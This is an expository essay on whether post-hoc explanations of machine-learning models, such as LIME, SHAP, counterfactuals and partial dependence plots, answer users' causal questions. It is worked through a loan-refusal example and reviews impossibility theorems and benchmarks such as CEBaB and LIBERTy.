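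Sometimes the audience doesn't want a causal explanation. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis whose users weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

Explanatory pragmatism is therefore broader than the causal-judgement criterion, which covers only inferences about interventions, but the criterion is more explicit about truth. Suppose the bank falsely tells an applicant that it refuses anyone who has not seen a debt adviser. She sees one, who gets her default cleared. The falsehood has served her purpose, but she is still wrong about what the model responds to, so by the criterion the bank has not explained why it refused her. Nyrup and Robinson would probably agree, since they regard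 misleading explanations as parasitic on honest ones, as lies are on sincere assertions.

*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises the framework to treat explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information. This seems right for the applicant, whose questions will change as she gets answers. If she learns that she can't clear her default before next year, she'll want to know what else would work, and the surrogate that answered her first question may be wrong about the second.

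### Turning questions into a risk

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scan study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish, puts much of this into a formula. It describes an interpretability task by three things. The first, $\mu$, is a probability distribution over causal questions, which records how much each question matters. $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of surrogates that the analyst is willing to consider, and $D$ measures how far a surrogate's answer is from the truth. Let $\mathfrak{C}$ be the target model together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ the true answer to a question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ the answer implied by a surrogate $e$. The risk of $e$ is its expected error:

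$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

The best surrogate is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk, which is called the residual risk. If the residual risk is high, no member of $\mathcal{E}$ can be used to answer the questions well.

Ordinary fidelity fits this formula. Let $\mu$ give equal weight to 1,000 questions, each asking what the model decides for one applicant, and let $D$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then A has a risk of 0.012 and B has a risk of 0.07, which are just their shares of disagreement with the model. With other questions, the same two surrogates do very differently:

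| Question | Asked about | True answer | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model decide? | all 1,000 applicants | varies | 988 | 930 |
| Would clearing the default reverse the refusal? | the 100 refused | yes | 0 | 93 |
| Would moving out of N reverse the refusal? | the 98 refused in N | no | 0 | 98 |
| Would a fall to a low income have led to a refusal? | the 830 approved without low incomes | no | 830 | 0 |

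Anyone who cites A's 98.8 per cent as evidence about how to reverse a refusal is using the first row to answer a question from the second. *Dead Salmons* calls this kind of error an estimand/claim mismatch, meaning that the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

The last row shows that A is the better explanation for some questions. An approved applicant who is about to take a pay cut may want to know whether waiting to apply would have changed the decision. Her income doesn't affect the model's decision. B implies that it does, while A is right about all 830 people in her position.

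A surrogate can have the lowest risk available and still explain nothing. Suppose a share $w$ of callers to an advice line ask about clearing a default and the rest ask about a fall in income. A's risk is $w$, and B's is $0.07w + (1-w) = 1 - 0.93w$, so B has the lower risk when $w$ is above about 0.52. At that threshold, each surrogate is wrong about 52 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a coin toss would be.

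How low the risk has to be depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose clearing a default costs £500 and the loan is worth £2,000 to each applicant. An applicant whose surrogate implies that clearing the default will work should try it if such advice is right more than a quarter of the time. B's only mistake is to discourage 7 people who would each have gained £1,500, which loses £10,500 of a possible £150,000, while A discourages everyone and loses all of it. An analyst can build these costs into $D$ instead of scoring every mistake as 1. An auditor who has to certify that a model never uses ethnicity would tolerate far less error than the applicants, since a single case might be unlawful.

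The bank will usually have to estimate the risk from a sample of questions. If an analyst tests B's answers about clearing defaults for 20 of the 100 refused applicants, chosen at random, she has about a one in five chance of finding no mistakes. This is why *Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report a range of uncertainty along with their preferred explanation.

### When several explanations tie

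A task is identifiable if exactly one surrogate in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that the analyst declared unimportant in advance. The debt tree and the credit-score tree were tied for the lowest risk when they were compared only on past applications, because they agreed on all of them, but changing the debt entry alone broke the tie.

The same problem can arise inside a network. *Dead Salmons* gives a small example, adapted here to the loan model. A share $p$ of applicants have a past default. Two internal units, $M_1$ and $M_2$, each copy the default entry, and the network refuses the applicant if either unit is on. An explanation names the units that matter, and an analyst tests it by switching off the others and checking whether the decisions stay the same. The decisions stay the same if she keeps only $M_1$, only $M_2$, or both. If she keeps neither, the network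 approves everyone, which changes the decision for the share $p$. So three explanations tie with a risk of zero.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not break the tie, because $M_1$ and $M_2$ play identical roles. It also rules out the explanation that names both units, which is the best one once the analyst asks about interventions on single units. If she forces $M_1$ on, the network refuses everyone. The explanation that names only $M_2$ implies that forcing $M_1$ on has no effect, which is wrong for every applicant without a default. If the original question and the four questions about forcing one unit on or off have equal weight, and $p$ is 0.1, each single-unit explanation has a risk of 0.2, while the explanation that names both units still has a risk of zero.

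Asking fewer questions would not have broken the tie. An explanation that is correct on every question in a long list is also correct on every shorter list taken from it, so dropping questions can add explanations to the tie but never remove one. Let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of explanations that are correct on every question in $\mu$. If $\mu'$ includes all the questions in $\mu$, then $Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu)$.

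This proof assumes that at least one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ is exactly right, which is rarely true of surrogates. Without that assumption, dropping questions can produce a unique winner. On the advice line, A and B tie when $w$ is 100/193. If the analyst drops the questions about income, B wins outright with a risk of 0.07, but that result is no use to the callers who asked about their incomes. *Dead Salmons* states without qualification that narrowing $\mu$ cannot secure identifiability, but its argument covers only the case where an explanation is exactly right.

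Explanations that tie at zero risk agree about every question in $\mu$, so a user who has only those questions can safely rely on any of them. A tie can do harm when someone uses the explanation for something else. An engineer who wants the network to stop considering defaults might read the explanation that names only $M_1$, switch off that unit, and find that the network still refuses the same people. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the tied explanations, which would have warned her. When explanations tie at a risk above zero, even the original user has to be careful. A and B tie on the advice line by making opposite mistakes, so a caller's answer depends on which one the adviser has.

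### Choosing the questions to suit the surrogate

If the purpose decides which questions count, a bank that wants to defend A can say that its purpose is to reassure people about falls in income. A then has a risk of zero, but so does the rule "approve everyone". It seems that any surrogate can count as an explanation if its defenders choose a convenient purpose.

*Dead Salmons* concedes that its framework lets researchers choose a task that favours a particular explanation. It asks only that they report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Once $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ are fixed, it is an objective matter which surrogate has the lowest risk. This is a good answer to the objection that the criterion makes truth a matter of taste. The bank can choose which questions to ask, but the answers depend on the model, so no choice of purpose will make A right about clearing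 a default.

Disclosure alone would not help the refused applicant, though. She could receive A with an honest note about what it is for and still have no explanation of her refusal. For Nyrup and Robinson, whose purpose counts depends on the conversation in which people make and assess the claim. They give the example of Mo, who says he understands his fridge and means only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because he now has repairs in mind. Whether he is right to think that Jill understands it depends on whether she can repair fridges, even if she has no wish to do so.

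When the applicant asks whether the bank has explained how she could get approved, this standard doesn't allow the bank to answer by citing A's success with a different question. But the standard can also work against her. When the bank's managers discuss whether A explains the model well enough for their own purposes, her needs have no direct bearing on whether they are right. Nyrup and Robinson say their framework makes such conflicts over purposes visible. It doesn't settle which purposes the bank ought to serve, which is a question for ethics and law.

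Once the parties have agreed on a purpose, they have much less freedom in choosing the questions. If the aim is to help refused applicants get approved, the bank has to include every change those applicants could realistically make, and it can't leave out clearing a default just because A does badly on it. The parties still have some freedom in choosing the weights, so an honest analyst can try a range of them. On the advice line, she would find that the choice between A and B depends on whether $w$ is above or below 0.52.

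### The person who uses the surrogate

The risk formula evaluates the answers that a surrogate implies, but the applicant acts on the answers she gives after reading it. *Dead Salmons* explicitly excludes studies of usability, where the target is what people understand. It says that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, and that analysts should choose $\mathcal{E}$ with this in mind. But a short rule can still mislead, so the formula covers only half of the causal-judgement criterion.

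One way to write the other half is to replace the surrogate's answer with the user's. Let $h(q,e)$ be the answer that she gives to question $q$ after seeing surrogate $e$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average error that her purpose can tolerate. The criterion then requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), h(q,e)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

For yes/no questions, a reader's error rate cannot exceed the surrogate's error rate plus the rate at which her answers differ from the surrogate's. If surrogate B is wrong 7 per cent of the time and its readers misinterpret it 10 per cent of the time, they will be wrong at most 17 per cent of the time. They might do much better. For example, someone who skims B and misses the words "or a low income" will think that clearing a default always works, and she will be right about all 100 refusals.

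A low error rate is still not enough, because the surrogate has to *enable* the judgements, so they must be compared with what people would have thought without it. Many people with a default on their record will suspect that it was the reason for the refusal. Suppose all 100 already believe, correctly, that clearing it would help. If they then read B carefully and trust it, the 7 with low incomes will change their minds and be wrong. B would leave the group worse off, even though its risk is only 0.07.

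## Proofs about what explanations can reveal

We could find the mistakes in surrogates A and B because we knew the rule the bank's model follows. A refused applicant doesn't know the rule, and has to infer from the decision and its explanation how the model would respond to a change. Several theorems limit what she can infer, mostly by the same argument. If two models produce the same explanation but respond to the change in opposite ways, she can't tell from the explanation which of them the bank is using.

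### Equal scores from opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the result that bears most directly on SHAP. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction over some baseline, which for SHAP is usually the training data:

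$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of single features, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, at least when it fills in unrevealed features by the setting rule. Integrated Gradients also has both, provided the model is smooth enough. It averages the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the applicant's.

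Suppose the bank's model adds up points for each entry, and its applicants are spread evenly over five credit bands. Our applicant is in band 3. Here are three models that differ only in the points they give for the credit band:

| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Average | SHAP score at band 3 | Effect of moving up to band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | +1 | +1 |
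| Q | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| R | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | +1 |

P and Q give her the same points and the same SHAP score, but moving up a band helps her under P and hurts her under Q. P and R treat bands 2 to 4 identically but give her different SHAP scores because they differ in band 5, which is not her band.

The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature changes within a certain range. She may apply any rule she likes to the scores. Let her specificity be the chance that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and her sensitivity the chance that she accepts the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

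$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either hypothesis with straight-line behaviour outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size are usually rich enough. To build the counterexample, Bilodeau and colleagues start with a model that fits the first hypothesis inside the range, and tilt its straight line outside the range until the score reaches some chosen value, such as zero. The tilt changes the model's average output but not its behaviour near the applicant. They then do the same for the second hypothesis, so the user sees the same score from both models.

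Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival. Model R shows why this doesn't follow. The credit band's score is zero because the applicant's points for her band happen to equal the average, even though every step up would gain her points.

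### How bad is it on average?

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about the network that a bank has actually trained. Training may rarely produce models like Q. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages. They consider models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at the input $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time.

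However, their proof also sets the baseline average of $x$ to zero, and the result depends on that choice. When $n = 2$, with a baseline average of 0.7 for $x$ and 0.51 for $x^2$, the signs disagree only about 4 per cent of the time. This baseline is much closer to the input, so the score reflects more of what happens near the input.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and asked, among other things, whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range would increase the output more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients, which are not both complete and linear, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

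The SHAP result depends on the experiment's rule for turning scores into answers, which treated a higher score as evidence for raising the feature. This rule would fail even for a linear model, where SHAP's score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If the model penalises debt, an applicant with below-average debt gets a positive score for it, so the rule would favour borrowing more even though that would hurt her application. If she knows how far she is from the average, she can divide the score by that distance and recover the weight exactly. The experiment therefore shows that a natural way of reading SHAP scores works badly, but leaves open whether a better-informed reader could have learned something from them.

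### Gradients and other explanations

Linear models are one exception to the theorem. Another is the gradient, the list of the model's slopes at the applicant's input, which gives the right answer about small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as if a single size of change were small enough for every model, but in their proof they choose the size separately for each model. No single size works for every model, because a function can be flat at the applicant's input and climb steeply just beyond it.

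Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build a more general theory on that point. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and give the right prediction for this applicant, then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation is informative if the remaining models form a less complex set. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

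A model's prediction and gradient at one point are enough to identify it if the user knows that it is linear. If she knows only that it is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, because anyone can change a candidate with the wrong gradient in a tiny region around the applicant to make the gradient right, without affecting its predictions for a given sample of other people. Counterfactual explanations are also uninformative about differentiable functions in general, as is SHAP about decision trees in general. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the function can change, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are shallow.

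One example from Günther and colleagues is more encouraging for surrogates than they suggest. It involves models that stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient at a point is useless for estimating the line's slope, because a wiggle can give it any value. But a least-squares line fitted over a region with standard deviation $s$ gets the slope right to within $\varepsilon/s$. They class LIME with the gradient methods, but a LIME-style surrogate fitted over a reasonably wide region would succeed here.

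They conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. This is too strong for counterfactual explanations. If the bank correctly reports that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £31,000, she learns exactly what would happen if she changed only her income to that value, even though the report rules out few models. By the causal-judgement criterion this could be enough. But it doesn't tell her whether she would get the loan with that income if she reapplied a year later, when her age has changed too.

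### Why not ask the model?

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising the credit entry by up to 0.05 could ever change the output by 0.01 or more, and she knows that the output cannot change by more than the entry does. If the output changes by that much at some point in the range, it must also differ from its starting value at every point less than 0.01 away. With three evenly placed queries, every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a query, so at least one query is certain to detect the change.

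The number of queries needed grows quickly when several entries change at once. With ten entries, such a grid has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points, assuming the output changes no faster than the entry that changes most. Bilodeau and colleagues choose queries at random, and about 20,000 give them a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting the change. They show that the number needed grows exponentially and that no method can do much better in the worst case.

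For simple questions, though, querying the model directly takes little computation. In the experiments, getting the right answer about each feature took 20 runs of the network. The SHAP scores for the tabular data were averages over 100 baseline samples and 500 sampled subsets of features, but mostly did no better than guessing.

LIME learns about the target only by running it, so its surrogate can draw only on those runs and on the assumption that a simple formula fills the gaps between them. If the bank already knows which change the applicant has in mind, it should make that change on her form and run the network instead of relying on the surrogate.

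A surrogate is useful when nobody knows which question to ask. Someone given the wolf and husky classifier could test the effect of snow by editing it out of the photographs, but they would first have to suspect that snow mattered. LIME can give them a reason to suspect it, and they can then use direct queries to confirm it. A surrogate is also useful to someone who cannot run the target, such as the applicant at home considering several jobs. She needs a rule that covers many possible changes and needs to know how far to trust it.

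In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider supply that range. Their main example is a decision tree trained on German credit data. It refuses an applicant with no savings, and the counterfactual explanation is that saving 100 marks would get her approved. According to the card, saving more would also work, her housing and other loans make no difference, and a change in her job or number of dependants might undo the result. Saving 100 marks would also not be enough if she opened a checking account, which few applicants would guess.

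The bank has used its access to the model to establish where the card's advice holds, so the card gives the applicant information that the theorems show she could not get otherwise. This is easy when the model is a decision tree, because the bank can read the regions off its branches. But a tree that simple hardly needs a surrogate, since the bank could publish the tree itself. The proposal will matter more if providers can produce equally reliable cards for models that nobody can read.

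### Two Shapley values for one prediction

So far SHAP has used the setting rule to fill in the unrevealed features, which gives interventional Shapley values. Using the observing rule instead gives conditional Shapley values. In Janzing and colleagues' example, where $f = x_1$ and the two features always match, the output at $(1, 1)$ is 1/2 above its average, so both versions divide 1/2 between the two features.

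Setting $x_2$ does not change the output, so the interventional values are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Under the observing rule, whichever feature comes first reveals the other and is credited with the whole 1/2. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both conditional values are 1/4.

The interventional values measure how the output changes, on average, when someone sets this entry on the form and leaves the others as they are in the population. The conditional values measure how much learning this entry changes our expectation of the output, which is a question about prediction and not yet a causal one.

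According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because the setting rule runs the model on inputs that never occur. In our example, these are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. But compare three functions that agree on all the data:

| Function | Interventional values at (1, 1) | Conditional values at (1, 1) | Changing only $x_1$ to 0 | Changing only $x_2$ to 0 |
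|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | output falls to 0 | no change |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | output falls to 0 | output falls to 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | no change | output falls to 0 |

The conditional values are the same in every row because they depend only on inputs that occur in the data, so they cannot distinguish a model that uses $x_1$ from one that uses $x_2$. An applicant who wants to change one entry and keep the other is asking about the inputs that Aas and colleagues want to avoid. If the entries must always match because they record the same salary in pounds and in pence, nobody can honestly change only one, and her question has no practical use.

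Chen and colleagues point out a use for the conditional version. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with the features the model used. An auditor could look for hidden stand-ins for ethnicity in the same way. Chen and colleagues admit that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find them, and the auditor would still need to edit the entries to learn which one the model responds to.

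*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which sets features in the world and lets the other features change in response before the model is run. For $f = x_1$, the result depends on why the features are equal. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, so the values are 1/4 and 1/4, the same as the conditional ones. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or something else causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the values are 1/2 and 0. Conditional values can therefore have a causal reading, but only for someone who already knows which feature, if either, causes the other.

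Recent work has mostly made this distinction more precise. *FADO* (2026) observes that the interventional version is causal only relative to a flat graph, in which no feature affects any other. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) finds that neither of the usual versions recovers effects in the process that generated the data. Its alternative, do-Shapley, needs a causal graph. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that do-Shapley concerns the real outcome, such as repayment, while causal Shapley values concern the model's prediction.

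Correlated features cause a further problem when the bank retrains its model. One training run may produce a model that relies on $x_1$, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on $x_2$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking has to change when the model does, a stable one has to stay the same, and a complete one has to rank one of the two features above the other. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the four-line core proof. The result does not affect explanations of one fixed model, but an applicant who spends a year improving the entry that mattered may then be assessed by a different model.

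### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To draw it for salary, the bank sets the salary entry on every application to £20,000, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for other salaries. If $s$ is the salary and $X_C$ stands for the other entries, the height of the curve is

$$\mathrm{PD}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}[f(s, X_C)].$$

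This is the same averaging that the setting rule uses, so the curve always gives the average effect on the network's output of setting the salary entry. For the curve to show the effect of salary on repayment as well, the other features must satisfy the back-door criterion, a condition that *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) attributes to Zhao and Hastie (2021). This means that none of them may be an effect of salary, and together they must block every path that runs backwards from salary to one of its causes and on to repayment. The network must also predict repayment well, including at the combinations of entries that the plot creates.

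The bank does not need to record every common cause. Suppose education affects salary, debt and credit history, and affects repayment only through these. Janzing and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that averaging over the other entries gives the right causal effect even if nobody has measured education. If education also makes people repay more reliably in some way not captured by the entries, part of education's effect will appear in the curve as an effect of salary.

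The condition fails for debt if lower debt raises the credit score, since the score is then an effect of debt. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot shows the natural direct effect, which leaves the other features at the values they had before the change. Suppose the predicted risk of default falls by 2 percentage points for each £1,000 of debt repaid and by 1 percentage point for each 10-point rise in credit score. If an applicant repays £1,000 and her score rises by 10 points as a result, her predicted risk falls by 3 percentage points, but the plot for debt shows a fall of 2. To plot the total effect, the bank needs a causal model of how debt affects the score.

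An average effect can be correct and still not match the effect for any individual. In the guarantor example, where $f = x_1 x_2$, the plot for income has a slope equal to the average guarantor share. If 5 per cent of applicants have a full guarantor and the rest have none, the plot's slope is 0.05, but the slope for income is 1 for applicants with a guarantor and 0 for the others.

### How wide LIME should sample

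In Poyiadzi and colleagues' experiment, a feature's weight changed sign with the size of the region. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that the width $\sigma$ can have the same effect in the tabular version of LIME. If the width is very small, all the surrogate's weights shrink to zero. If it is very large, every variant counts equally and the width no longer matters. In between, a weight can be positive at one width and negative at another.

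A two-word review shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive, "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.4, and an empty review 0.5. Let a variant with one word missing have weight $w$ and the empty one $w^2$, which is LIME's rule when the squared distance is the number of missing words. Without a penalty on the weights, the fitted weight for "bad" is

$$0.3 - 0.7\,\frac{w}{1 + w}.$$

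For small $w$ the weight is close to 0.3, because deleting "bad" from the full review lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4. When every variant counts equally, $w$ is 1 and the weight is −0.05, because the probability averages 0.40 over the variants that contain "bad" and 0.45 over those that don't. The weight changes sign at $w = 0.75$.

Both numbers are correct answers to causal questions, the first about deleting "bad" from this review and the second about deleting it from a random variant. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) supports the second reading for images. At large widths, a patch gets a high weight if the model's output near the original image is much higher when the patch is present. If LIME switches each patch on or off by an independent coin toss, the procedure is a randomised experiment on the model, and the weight estimates the patch's average effect.

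*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths because they avoid both the vanishing weights and the unpredictable changes of sign. This makes the explanation more stable, but it may answer a different question from the user's. The wide version would mislead someone who wants to know how deleting one word would change the classifier's output for this review. They could find out by deleting the word and running the classifier once.

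## Tests of local explanations against known answers

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP can mislead in the worst case, but a bank would want to know how often explanations of ordinary trained models are wrong. To find out, researchers score explanations against known answers about how the model responds to a change. They can get these answers by making the change and running the model again, by planting a feature that the model has to use, or by training the model on a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

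Such a score estimates the risk of an explanation, but not how well its readers use it.

### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built what they believed was the first large test of this kind on naturally written text. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and had crowdworkers rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. In their toy example, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the rewrite makes the lobster terrible. This produced 15,089 texts in all, and five crowdworkers gave each one a star rating.

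Abraham and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the rating and ran them on both versions of each review. The effect of the edit on a classifier $f$ is

$$f(\text{edited review}) - f(\text{original review}).$$

The classifier gives a probability for each number of stars, so the effect of editing a review is a list of five changes in probability. An explanation method has to estimate these changes without seeing the edited review.

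The correct answer is how the classifier responds, even where diners respond differently. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by BERT, an early language model, by 1.90 stars on average, and people's own ratings by 1.84. For service, the increases were 1.42 and 0.98 stars, so a correct explanation of this classifier has to include its exaggerated response to service.

One of the methods, S-Learner, is a surrogate like LIME, a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects of the review. CONEXP compares the classifier's average output for, for example, reviews with good food and reviews with bad food, without changing the food aspect of any review. TCAV and ConceptSHAP look for a direction inside the network that corresponds to an aspect and estimate how much it matters to the output. INLP and CausaLM remove the information about an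 aspect from the network's representation and record how the output changes.

The baseline was simple matching. It finds another real review with the same aspects as the edited one should have, and uses the classifier's output on that review instead. These are the average errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | Overall distance | Direction only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
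| S-Learner (surrogate) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues stress that most methods could not beat the baseline. This is clearest for the size of the effect. The surrogate did best by overall distance, both on BERT and on the three other classifiers they trained to predict one to five stars.

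However, a random guess is easy to beat. A harder baseline is an explanation that always predicts "no effect", whose error equals the size of the true effect. CausaLM seems to have done this by accident on another of the classifiers, an older kind of network called an LSTM. Its overall error and size error there were both 0.76 and its direction error was 1.00, as estimates close to zero would produce. Its overall error was still lower than matching's 0.86 and close to the surrogate's 0.73. The surrogate got the direction of the effects right much more often than chance, so it contained some causal information, but overall it was only slightly better than predicting no effect.

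The comparison was also unfair to some methods. TCAV gives the same estimate for the food in a review whether the edit makes the food good or removes any mention of it, so it could not have got both right. The known answers are slightly noisy too. In 176 cases two edits made the same change to the same review, and the resulting star ratings usually differed by at most one. The effect of each edit is exact, but no method could have predicted which wording the crowdworker would choose.

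Matching is a poor replacement for a surrogate because it gives the user the classifier's output on somebody else's review, with no rule she can apply to her next question. Its success is a reason to query the target.

### Changes that lead to other changes

CEBaB's crowdworkers changed one thing in a review and kept everything else the same, but in real life one change often causes others. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, therefore wrote a causal model for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o write the texts. In the model for a dataset of job applicants' personal statements, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other variables, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o turns the values of each applicant's variables into a statement, following a template and a short description of an imaginary author.

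To find out what the statement would have been if the applicant had been a man, they change the gender and recompute everything that depends on it, keeping all the random terms fixed. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the same template and author, with the randomness in its writing turned off. The other two datasets are interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence, and posts to a medical forum, from which it predicts a disease.

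They explained five models. Three had been trained on these texts, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1 had only been given instructions. They measured each method's error as the average of the three distances used in CEBaB. They also introduced order-faithfulness, which measures how often an explanation correctly implies which of two possible changes to the same text would raise each output more. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

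The best method was again a form of matching. It finds similar texts using a network fine-tuned on the same prediction task, and it had an error of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Having another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite the text with the change gave an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. On CEBaB, however, Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that rewriting by a language model beat matching.

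Toker and colleagues think rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models edit much as crowdworkers do, and imitating human edits raised a method's score. But the tests also differ in that CEBaB measures the effect of changing only the food, while LIBERTy measures the effect of changing gender along with everything it affects. Gemini had to infer those further effects, whereas matching could draw on texts produced by the same equations.

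Their comparison of prompts makes it hard to tell how much this mattered. They used a prompt specifying which variables may change as a result, and describe it as the best of four. On the job applications, though, a prompt instructing Gemini to keep everything else fixed had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). If the missing further effects were the main problem, that prompt should have done worse. Both prompts did much worse than the fine-tuned matching, so the choice between them doesn't affect the overall ranking.

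The winning method also had an advantage because its matching network is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the models being explained, one of which is also a DeBERTa. Its error was 0.16 on that model and 0.48 on GPT-4o, which nobody had trained on these texts. A method that works best when the user can train a near-copy of the target will be less helpful to someone with access only to a commercial model.

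LIBERTy's known answers depend on GPT-4o writing what it was told to. Human annotators found the intended values in 94 per cent of cases overall but only 85 per cent for the job applications. When GPT-4o leaves out the applicant's race, changing the race in the equations may barely change the text, so the recorded effect of race would be too small.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same design to these explanations. It changes one concept in a question, measures how much the model's answers change, and compares this with how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. A lending chatbot would score badly if it always cited income but its answers depended mainly on postcode.

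*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal model to produce explanations rather than to score them. The explanations give the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a feature would bring about an outcome in cases that currently lack both. The refused applicant is asking for this kind of probability when she asks about clearing her default.

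But to calculate this probability for image classifiers, Bjøru and colleagues need a causal model of the concepts and a way to turn concepts into images, and an error in either will affect the explanation. They demonstrate the method on classifiers of celebrity photographs. This can show that the explanations are readable, but a test like LIBERTy's is needed to check whether they are correct.

### Features that a model has to use

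Changing just one aspect of a photograph is hard, so researchers who work with images usually plant a feature and check whether the explanation identifies it. Yang (2019) built an early test of this kind in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model may not need the planted feature. In an earlier test by other researchers, each background appeared only with dogs or only with birds, and the correct explanation was supposed to highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it could classify them from either the animal or the background alone, so it was unclear which of the two an explanation should highlight.

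To ensure that only a known feature could predict the labels, they took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin toss, and altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. The birds no longer carry any information about the labels, so a network that gets over 95 per cent of new images right must be using the alteration. More generally, if they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.

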